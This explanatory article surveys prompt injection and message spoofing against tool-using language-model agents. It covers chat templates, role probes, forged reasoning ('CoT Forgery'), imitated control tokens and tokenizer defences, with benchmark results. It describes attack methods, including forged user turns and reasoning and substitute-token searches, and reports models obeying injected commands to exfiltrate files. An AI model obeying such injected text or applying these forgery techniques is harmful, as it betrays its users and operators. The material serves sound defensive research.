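# Defences against message spoofing and prompt injection in tool-using language model agents

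## What are prompt injection and message spoofing?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that, when the model reads it, makes the model do something neither its user nor its operator asked for. Message spoofing is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's text also passes as a message from a more trusted source, most often the user. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools (such as a search engine, a mail client or a command line) and reading the results. The stakes are highest for agents because a hijacked agent can send files, not just print bad text as a hijacked chatbot would. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, lists working exploits against Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot among the publicly disclosed cases.

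For example, a user might ask a mail assistant to summarise the day's mail. The assistant fetches five emails, one of them from a stranger. After a few lines of small talk, the stranger's email is formatted to look as if it has ended and the user has typed a new request to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the invoice.

### How an agent's messages become one text

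The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. The model inside such a system only reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and produces the next one. A surrounding program, called the harness, combines every message so far into a single sequence, called the context, and passes it to the model. The model generates tokens until it has produced either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request, such as one to fetch today's inbox. After a tool call, the harness stops the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and passes the longer sequence back to the model.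 The loop ends when the model produces an answer.

During a task, the model has only that one sequence to work from, apart from what training left in its weights. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain how odd this is in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*. A person can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes. For a model, its earlier reasoning, its user's request and a random web page are all tokens in the same sequence, and if someone deletes a turn, the model has no record that the exchange happened.

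A chat template is the set of formatting rules that combines separate messages into one context. It marks each message with a role, which is a label for the channel the text came through. OpenAI publishes the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models under the name harmony. In harmony, each message starts with a reserved vocabulary entry (number 200006), followed by a header naming the role, a second reserved entry (200008), the content, and a third reserved entry (200007) that closes the message. Reserved entries like these are called control tokens.

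In the harmony format, the mail example starts with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do. A developer message follows, with the operator's instructions and the list of tools; most people would call this the system prompt. The user's request for a summary is next, followed by the model's reasoning that it should fetch the mail, and then the tool call. The call ends in a control token that signals the harness to stop the model and run the tool. The next message has the tool's name in its header and all five emails as its content. The sequence ends with the opening of a new assistant message for the model to continue. OpenAI instructs developers to keep the earlier reasoning in place when a tool call has interrupted it, so that reasoning appears a few lines above the stranger's email in the model's input.

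Control tokens are useful because ordinary text should be unable to produce them. Ye and colleagues describe how providers sanitise a tag that someone types into a chat window, so that the model receives several ordinary tokens spelling out the tag instead of the single reserved token. The typed tag and the real one may look identical on screen, but they have different token IDs.

### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

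Roles began as a way to format prompts. Ye and colleagues recount that in 2020, GPT-3 often responded to a question with another question, so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to make the text resemble a dialogue. In 2022, ChatGPT turned those labels into tags that software inserted and users could not change. Developers later added a role for tool results and one for reasoning, each to solve an immediate engineering problem.

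Security now depends on the same tags. A user tag marks a request that needs a response. A reasoning tag marks the model's own conclusions, on which it should act. A tool tag marks outside material that the model should use but never obey. This use of tags is based on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system instructions outrank user instructions, and user instructions outrank anything in tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites Wallace and colleagues (2024) for the idea. OpenAI's harmony documentation gives a version with five levels, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

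According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some rules at the "root" level and a larger number of defaults that users or developers may override. Damianakis and Psounis compared the documents of several vendors and found broad agreement that tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages and messages from sub-agents carry no authority. The vendors differ on how far a model should trust its own earlier turns, and Damianakis and Psounis warn that their ranking is a summary and not a standard.

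The hierarchy describes how a model ought to behave. The chat template supplies the labels but doesn't enforce the hierarchy, so whether the model acts on the labels depends on training.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the operator's instructions. Until 2023, researchers mostly considered this case. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker's instructions are in material the model retrieves. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they built themselves. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted page is close to running untrusted code.

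They also catalogued the ways an attacker can deliver the text. The attacker can leave it on a web page or in a code repository and wait for an agent to read it, email it to the target, as in the mail example, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. The text need not be visible to people. Bing's chat sidebar followed instructions that were hidden from human readers on an open page.

Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection formally. Let the context be *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the set of data segments, such as emails and tool outputs. The model should follow instructions in *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as data. The attacker writes text *x* and places it in *u* (direct injection) or in one segment of *d* (indirect injection). The attack succeeds if the response meets the attacker's objective and violates the operator's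 policy or the user's intent. Because a model samples its output partly at random, the attacker looks for the *x* that makes success most probable.

This definition also separates injection from jailbreaking, which people often confuse with it. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to get content the model has learned to refuse, while an injection overrides somebody's instructions. For example, making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though a model wouldn't ordinarily refuse to do so. A trick question sent to a model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there are no instructions to override.

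### Obeying a stranger, or mistaking the stranger for the user

If the agent sends the invoice, one of two errors could be the cause. The model may have correctly identified the request as coming from a stranger's email and acted on it anyway. Or it may have attributed the request to the user and applied the hierarchy correctly based on that false premise. This misattribution is called role confusion, and message spoofing is the attack that exploits it.

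The two errors look the same in a model's output. In earlier studies, researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and often saw no change in the output. Ye and colleagues point out that either error would explain this result. Their measurements of models' internal states point towards misattribution, and they suggest that a model can mistake a command for the user's merely because it sounds like one. Which error occurred affects which defence will help. If the model has mistaken the email for a user message, teaching it to give tool results a lower rank helps little. A clearer boundary around the email is of little use when the model registers the boundary but disregards it.

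An attacker can imitate any message that the agent has a reason to trust:

| What the attacker forges | Why it might work | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| A user turn | Orders normally come from the user | The email seems to end and a new request from the user seems to follow |
| A system notice | System text outranks the user | The email includes an apparent notice from the operator about where invoices must go |
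| A tool result | Agents rely on tools for facts | A fake address lookup gives the attacker's address as that of the accounts department |
| The model's own reasoning | A model acts on conclusions it has already reached | A passage in the style of the model's reasoning concludes that forwarding is part of the task |
| A message from another agent | Agents that share work accept tasks from each other | The email carries an apparent hand-off from a bookkeeping agent |

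PIAtlas, the taxonomy at the centre of Damianakis and Psounis's survey, puts such forgeries in a class called "structural spoofing". It sorts injections by which part of the text an attacker changes while the underlying request stays fixed. In structural spoofing, that part is the apparent source. The other classes cover changes to the instruction itself (such as cancelling earlier ones), how easily filters can read the text, the reason to comply, the situation (a fiction or a special "mode") and the form of the reply. Structural spoofing includes five techniques, which are plain-text role labels and separators, fake control tokens, tags or data fields that make text look like trusted data, invented conversation turns, and fake tool results. The class is a little narrower than message spoofing. If an attacker claims in ordinary prose to be the user, PIAtlas classes this as social engineering,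 although a model that accepts the claim makes the same mistake about the source.

Attackers use spoofing much more often against defended targets. Damianakis and Psounis found it in 35% of 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and in 76% of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people refined their attacks against a simulated mail assistant with defences. A language model labelled the templates, and its labels agreed closely with those the first author assigned blind to a sample of 300. The 76% measures how often attackers tried spoofing, not how often it worked. Only about 2% of distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition reached their objective.

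### What the attacker controls

The attacker in the mail example can only send an email. In the usual threat model for indirect injection, the attacker writes content that the agent will read but has no control over anything else, such as the system prompt, the user's account, the model's weights, the harness or the tools. Damianakis and Psounis assume much the same, and add that the attacker knows roughly what kind of application is running, but not the exact wording of its system prompt, and may search for effective text manually or automatically. Greshake and colleagues stressed that such attacks require little skill or access. A malicious tool falls outside this threat model, and the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a separate risk, a compromise of the tool supply chain.

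### Four measures

Studies of defences report their results in a few standard rates. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines three of them. The benchmark tests agents in simulated banking, office, travel and Slack environments, and pairs each user's task with an attacker's goal.

Suppose a team gives the mail assistant 100 ordinary tasks with no attack present, and it completes 90, so its benign utility is 90%. The team then builds 200 cases, each of which combines a task with a malicious email. In 30 of them the assistant does what the attacker wanted, so the attack success rate is 15%. In 150 the user gets a correct result and nothing harmful happens, so utility under attack is 75%. In the remaining 20 the assistant resists the attack but fails to complete the user's task. *AgentDojo* credits a task under attack only if there were no malicious side effects. A looser count that included every completed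 user task would also credit some of the 30 hijacked cases.

The false positive rate applies to defences that flag, alter or block content. If a filter blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless emails, the rate is 2%. At that rate, a user who receives 50 harmless emails a day would lose about one of them daily.

An attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict count, in which an attack succeeds only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal with the right details, but a separate test in the paper counts any call to the tool that the attacker named. Forwarding an invoice to a mistyped address would count only in the separate test. A score of zero can also mislead, because it may reflect hesitation rather than resistance. In the same paper's trials, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, fell for no attacks under the default system prompt,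 but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could measure resistance separately.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also reports the share of cases in which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one of twenty succeeds would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

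No single rate is enough to judge a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard in front of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated against the defended agent still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

### Where a defence could act

Defences could stop the malicious email at several points. Before the agent reads it, software can check whether it came from the sender it names, and a sanitiser can delete or rewrite the suspect passage. When the harness builds the context, it can prevent any part of the email from becoming a control token and add a source label that marks every line as outside text. The model's training then determines whether it attributes the request to the email and declines to act on it.

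If all of that fails and the model writes a tool call to forward the invoice, the harness can still check the call before carrying it out. It can refuse any recipient who is not on an approved list, or ask the user to confirm. The Frontier Model Forum, which uses a very similar email example, notes that the theft requires untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An assistant that can read mail but not send it cannot forward an invoice, though a stranger's email could still corrupt the summary it writes.

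## How do language models decide who wrote a message?

The context holds everything the mail assistant needs to tell the stranger's email from the user's request. To find out who wrote a passage, a model only has to look back to the last control token and read the role beside it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) can do this with two layers. Much larger models still get it wrong. Ye and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' internal states.

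### Role probes

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the context. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of a token from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe predicts accurately on new text, the activations encode that property in an easily readable form.

A probe trained on ordinary chats would be no use for studying roles. User messages have user tags, but they also sound like questions and requests, so the probe might learn the sound and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the tag:

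1. They took 1,250 passages of neutral web text, such as a notice for a barbecue class.
2. They wrapped each passage in each of five role tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool).
3. They ran all the copies through a model and recorded the activations of the tokens between the tags.
4. They trained a probe to predict from the activations which tag surrounded a token.

For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call P(reasoning | *h*ₜ) the token's "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the corresponding probabilities for the user and tool roles.

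In a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness on the probe when the tags were correct, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the final answers. When every tag was deleted, the reasoning still averaged 83%, although the probe had learned only the effect of tags. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and 2% Userness.

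So tagging text as reasoning and writing it in the style of reasoning have much the same effect inside the model, and when the tag and style conflict, style has the stronger effect. The pattern held for user text from 200 real conversations, in four open-weight models. When Ye and colleagues put that text inside tool tags, where a command in the stranger's email would sit, it still scored 76–88% Userness and never more than 20% Toolness. Readings for the system role, by contrast, depended on position. They fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, and inserting system tags further down had no effect.

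### Forged reasoning

If models judge who wrote a text by its style, an attacker should be able to get a model to accept forged reasoning as its own. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. A second language model writes a passage in the style of the target's reasoning, concluding that the request is acceptable, and the attacker adds it to a user message or a web page. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, they complied with about 60% on average. The GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52%, while o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models exceeded 80%.

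In those tests, the attacker is the user. To test indirect injection, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command line and a file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. When the page contained an ordinary hidden command to upload the file, most models uploaded it in 0–2% of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%, depending on the model.

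A forgery's success depended heavily on its style and hardly at all on its argument. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as that the request is fine because the user is wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. When another model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the phrases and terse syntax typical of the target model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. Just replacing "The user" with "The request" cut success by 19%.

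Attempts with higher probe readings succeeded more often. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Across 626 attempts, the group with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time and the group with the highest succeeded 90% of the time.

Because user commands have no uniform style to strip out, Ye and colleagues studied ordinary injections by varying the claimed source. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload the secrets file. Some templates stated in plain prose whose text it was, and others borrowed message headers from other models' chat templates. Only 24% of the templates attributed the command to the user, but these made up all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest Userness group to 70% in the highest. It also rose with Userness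 when comparing only templates that attributed the command to the user.

A model can learn to resist such attacks without getting any better at telling who wrote what. Ye and colleagues remark that the leading closed models now mostly withstand forged reasoning, but seem to do so by distrusting their own reasoning when it sounds wrong. They call this "attack memorisation". A model with what they call "role perception" would instead disregard the forgery because it sits in a tool result, whatever its wording. A model that relies on suspicious patterns can't limit its suspicion to forgeries, so it must also doubt its real reasoning. Its written reasoning then becomes a poorer guide to what it will do, since the model no longer reliably acts on it. Attackers can also keep rewording a forgery until it passes. This explanation of the closed models' resistance is plausible, but Ye and colleagues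 ran their probes only on open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, not on closed ones.

### Does misattribution cause the obedience?

Probe readings are only correlated with attack success, and rewording a forgery changes more than its apparent author. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then asked whether what the probe detects affects the model's behaviour or only accompanies it.

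Two interventions failed to settle this. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations without changing the text. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed the success rate of attacks built on 16 harmful requests. Steering along a direction built to separate compliance from refusal also barely changed it, so the method was too weak to show anything. Mogford also tried patching, which replaced the activations of a successful forgery with those of its reworded version. Success dropped from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. Mogford leans towards the thermometer explanation, in which CoTness correlates with success without causing it, for two other reasons. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded forgeries lay outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness no longer predicted success when the forgeries compared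 had the same style.

Charles Ye agreed with Mogford that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement, but replied that the causal claim was never based on steering along it. Ye argues that the experiment with 212 templates is better evidence because its command never changes. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with the real tags, respond to a claimed role and cause compliance, and Ye argues that anything that did all this would more or less be role perception. Ye concedes that the forged-reasoning experiment is messier. Ye's argument also relies on the assumption that a claim like "this is from the user" works only by changing the perceived author, but a model might instead take it as information that the user has approved the request.

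Later steering work on gpt-oss-20b supports Ye's position. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for a command introduced as the user's and the same command introduced as a tool's. Adding it to the tool version raised attack success from nearly zero to almost 80%, and subtracting it from the user version brought success close to zero. The experiment covered only one small model, with 50 runs per setting, and tested user commands rather than forged reasoning. The probes gave a less clear signal in an exploratory test on Qwen and Gemma models. In that test, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used readings for the system role as a sign of injection and reports scores from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

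### Content cues and structure cues

A spoofed message often has a fake boundary as well as the right style. Edelman and colleagues set out to separate these two kinds of cue. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message. Structure cues are the tokens around it that seem to show where it starts and who sent it. A model should use structure and treat only real control tokens as boundaries, but it could instead accept anything that resembles one.

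In their test, "Who Said What", Edelman and colleagues gave a model a conversation, picked a snippet that occurs in it exactly once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. They measured the model's answer by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". To test content cues, they pasted several consecutive messages into a single one with no marks between them, so that a user's request might end up in the middle of a tool result. To test structure cues, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of who wrote the message, and added imitation message boundaries written in ordinary tokens.

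Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation boundaries did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation boundaries did. The results changed with the wording of the question, so Edelman and colleagues don't claim that any model has a fixed preference. Still, the Gemini result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models rely on style alone. Ye and colleagues treat style as the main cue but also count position and plain declarations as forgeable cues, so the two accounts are more similar than they seem.

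### Comparing a forged request with a real one

To measure how well a full forgery works on agents, with both content and structure, Edelman and colleagues used the simulated office in *AgentDojo*. They drew over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task for each model. In the control runs, the user asked for the first task and, once it was done, for the attacker's task too. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task. The attacker's request arrived inside a tool result, made to look as though the result had ended and the user had spoken again. Dividing the injection rate by the control rate gives a ratio, and the table starts with the models that had the highest:

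| Model | Ratio | Obeyed the forgery | Obeyed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio is there because a low attack success rate has several possible causes. Some of the attacker's tasks are blatantly malicious, such as sending a security code to a stranger and deleting the evidence, and a model may refuse them whoever asks. It may also just fail at the task. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 22.0% of the forged requests, which sounds fairly resistant until one sees that it carried out only 34.8% of the same requests from the real user. GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished the two. (Edelman and colleagues put the Opus 5 figure above 100% down to sampling error.)

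A model that obeyed every instruction in a tool result, without mistaking it for the user's, would also score near 100%. Edelman and colleagues have other evidence against that explanation. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, whether the user had sent particular passages. The models wrongly attributed a passage in a tool result to the user exactly when the passage belonged to an injection that had fooled them.

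The second version of a 2026 paper, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, withdraws the first version's interpretation that models make the opposite error, recognising a forgery and obeying it anyway. The first version reported that models flagged fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and acted on it in 99.3%. However, the measure of flagging had mostly matched negated phrases. Two blind judges reviewed 150 repeated responses and did not agree on any in which the model had read the claim as fabricated.

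The attackers in the table could put any characters they liked into the tool result because the harness escaped nothing, an advantage that real attackers may lack. Escaping replaces characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with harmless substitutes, so that text can't appear to end the field that contains it. The harness did split imitation control tokens into ordinary tokens, so the forgeries lacked any influence that a genuine control token would add.

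Edelman and colleagues also tested two models with tool formats that escape text. In *AgentDojo*'s default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, and the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. In JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore reduced the ratio for GPT-5.4 only a little, and protected Opus 5 only in *AgentDojo*'s format.

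A model's score also depends on the test. In a simpler set of tasks that Edelman and colleagues built, the forgery succeeded more than 95% of the time against five of six models. It succeeded 72.5% of the time against the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though that model barely distinguished forged requests from real ones in *AgentDojo*.

### Why training against one cue leaves the other

Edelman and colleagues explain all this as a failure to generalise. In ordinary training data, the style of a message, its apparent boundary and its control token all indicate the same role. A model can identify the role correctly by relying on any of them, so training does not favour the secure one.

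Their two-layer transformer makes this exact. Its task is to decide whether the latest message before the model's response came from the user or a tool. Let ℓ(*x*) = log(*D*ᵤ(*x*)/*D*ₜ(*x*)), where *D*ᵤ(*x*) and *D*ₜ(*x*) are the probabilities of token *x* in user text and tool text. A positive ℓ means that the token is more typical of users. The first layer averages ℓ over nearby tokens to get a content score *C*ⱼ at each position *j*. It also records whether a real or an imitation message start comes just before. The second layer computes

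*z* = Σⱼ αⱼ[(1 − *w*)*C*ⱼ + *w* *r*ⱼ]

and answers "user" if *z* is positive and "tool" if it is negative. Here *r*ⱼ is +1 where the token is the word "user", −1 where it is "tool" and 0 elsewhere. The weight *w* sets how far the model relies on role words over content, and αⱼ is the attention that position *j* receives.

Attention can give more weight to role words that follow a message start. A setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much an imitation start counts. At η = 0 imitations have no effect, and at η = 1 they count as much as real starts. If the training data contain no imitation starts, η always multiplies zero. A safe model (η = 0) and a vulnerable one (η = 1) then give the same outputs on every training example, so training on those examples cannot select between them.

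Edelman and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers in three stages. The first stage used token streams in which a tenth of the documents had plain-text message boundaries and the rest had none. The second used clean conversations with real control tokens. In the third, half the documents contained a message whose content imitated the other role, paired with the correct response. Misleading content fooled the models only before the third stage, and imitation boundaries fooled them only after it. A forgery that combined both worked before and after. The attention patterns had moved from content to the nearest role word at the start of an apparent message, whether or not a real control token preceded it.

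The same thing happened in a full-sized model. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on "Who Said What", one against misleading content and one against imitation boundaries. They then measured how often each named the right source, using attacks that neither had met in training:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation boundaries |
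|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own boundaries | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation boundaries | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

This was a question-and-answer task, so it doesn't show how the two copies would behave as agents. A developer could train against both cues at once. Edelman and colleagues accept that this might entirely solve the spoofing they studied, but warn that training on known cases doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the right rule. Ye and colleagues have the same worry about memorisation.

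Failure to generalise seems the most useful of the three explanations, because it accounts for the other two. If models can learn any cue that worked in training, some will rely on style and others on structure, and further training can move a model from one weak cue to another. Defenders can also test for this failure by changing the kind of cue in an attack, not just the wording, and checking whether the model still resists.

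### Instruction conflicts without an attacker

Even when no message is forged, models also rely on unreliable cues to choose between conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as two different names for the same file, and varied position, chat role and text label separately without changing the wording. When both instructions were in one message, the first won 72–95% of the conflicts in which the model followed either. Splitting them into two messages cut that share by 20 to 61 percentage points. An operator's instruction at the start of the system message won at most 17% of its conflicts with later instructions on Qwen 3 models and at most 42% on Qwen 3.5. It won 63% and 76% on the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system, developer and user messages.

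The real system role could even make an instruction weaker. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, when the operator's instruction came first, models followed it over a conflicting one less often if it was in the system (or developer) message than if it was labelled text in a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in every model, with thinking on or off. The cause may be the tool definitions, which chat templates put in the same message, rather than the role itself. Tasks that offered no tools showed no such drop.

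Other cues have smaller effects. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages, by 3 points on average. A change of language apparently helps a model distinguish one source from another. The authority of the source can also matter little. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The agent's next action differed in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% of cases where the statement supported that evidence.

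Correctly identifying who wrote each message wouldn't settle every conflict between instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instructions in only 10% of trials, but its activations contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict.

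## Can message boundaries be made impossible to forge?

Message boundaries can be made impossible to forge in the sense that whoever runs the tokenizer, the program that turns text into token IDs, can guarantee that nothing in the stranger's email becomes a control token. But Edelman and colleagues tested imitation boundaries made of ordinary tokens, and these still fooled models. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how much more effective real control tokens would make a forgery.

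### One string, two encodings

A tokenizer works in two stages. It first finds the written forms of control tokens and uses a table to replace them with their reserved IDs. A subword model then breaks the remaining text into common fragments and looks up their IDs. The chat template depends on the first stage, because it writes its markers as ordinary characters that the tokenizer must turn into control tokens. But a standard harness runs the same tokenizer over the messages too, so if the stranger has typed the characters of a marker into the email, the tokenizer also turns those into a control token.

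Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example using Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. By default, the tokenizer turns the marker that opens an assistant turn into the single ID 32001. With `split_special_tokens` on, it turns the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to identical text, so someone reading a log of the prompt couldn't tell which one the model received. Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default behaviour to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

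Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state what an unforgeable boundary requires. Let *C* be the set of reserved IDs that the chat template uses, and let *E*(*t*) be the set of IDs that the tokenizer produces from a text *t*. The boundary is unforgeable when

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅

for every text *t* that an attacker could write. The attacker may know the template and every ID in *C*, since developers of open-weight models publish both. A standard tokenizer fails on the most obvious *t*, which is a control token's own written form.

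### How much the control token adds

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains by imitating the target model's template. The baseline injection puts an attention-grabbing line and a command into a tool result as plain text. The ChatInject attack wraps the line in the model's system markers and the command in its user markers. Across six open-weight models, this raised average attack success on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. The gain varied by model. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 went from 0% to 57.3%, while Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between messages, went from 16.5% to 17.7%.

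Adding markers changes both the look of the text and the IDs that the model receives. To find out which matters, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, kept the characters fixed and changed only the IDs. For each attack they built three prompts that decode to exactly the same text:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers become control tokens, as they do by default.
- **Split:** the forged markers become ordinary tokens.
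- **Matched:** the forged markers become control tokens, but ordinary words in the tool result break into unusually small pieces, until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.

The matched version is a control. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and the extra tokens might upset a model by themselves. They hardly did, as the matched and reserved versions never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. Comparing matched with split therefore shows what the control tokens are worth. The table gives attack success when the attacker wanted a harmful tool call:

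| Model | Control tokens kept (matched) | Markers split | Plain-word labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

InjecAgent also includes cases in which the attacker tries to steal data. Across these and the harmful-call cases, splitting the markers lowered the attacker's success rate by 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the rate by 8 points for harmful calls and had no measurable effect on data theft.

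Qwen3-8B seems to use its written reasoning to infer from the text that a new turn has begun. When Zhan and colleagues switched off this reasoning, the success rate of attacks with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks with control tokens did slightly better than before, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 50. Deng and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported that splitting markers had no effect on this model, because the probability of the attacker's tool call only moved from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny shift on their own data, but the same way of splitting lowered the attack's actual success rate by 54 points. The probability had been too close to its maximum to show the difference.

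A model converts each token ID into a learned list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the marker positions in the forged prompt. On Llama-3.1, attack success stayed at 96.1% when they substituted the vector of a different control token, but fell to 58.4% when they used the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. They suggest that control-token vectors appear only at real message boundaries during chat training, so the model learns to treat them as a sign that a new turn has begun. A comparison of three pairs of models, before and after chat training, fits this explanation. All three favoured the control token over its split form after the training, and none did before it.

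The control token helped less over complete tasks. In *AgentDojo*, where an attack counts only if it reaches its goal, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B.

An attacker who knows that the tokenizer splits forged markers can look for a substitute. Zhan and colleagues chose six respellings of the markers in advance, then searched 115 to 133 candidates per model and tested the best on fresh cases. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time with no defence. With the defence in place, it succeeded 52.8% of the time using the best of the six respellings and 92.2% using the substitute found by the search. On GLM-4.5, the corresponding rates were 72.0%, 26.3% and 70.4%. On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the winning substitute was an ordinary token whose vector lies near the control token's. These attacks get much of the same effect as forged markers from tokens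 that anyone may type. They don't break the unforgeability condition, because no reserved ID reaches the model.

### What the usual flag misses

The standard advice to people who run their own models is to switch on `split_special_tokens`, which Hugging Face added to its Transformers library in August 2023. The flag splits only tokens that a model's configuration declares "special". Many configurations declare the role markers special but list the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary added tokens, which the flag leaves intact without raising an error.

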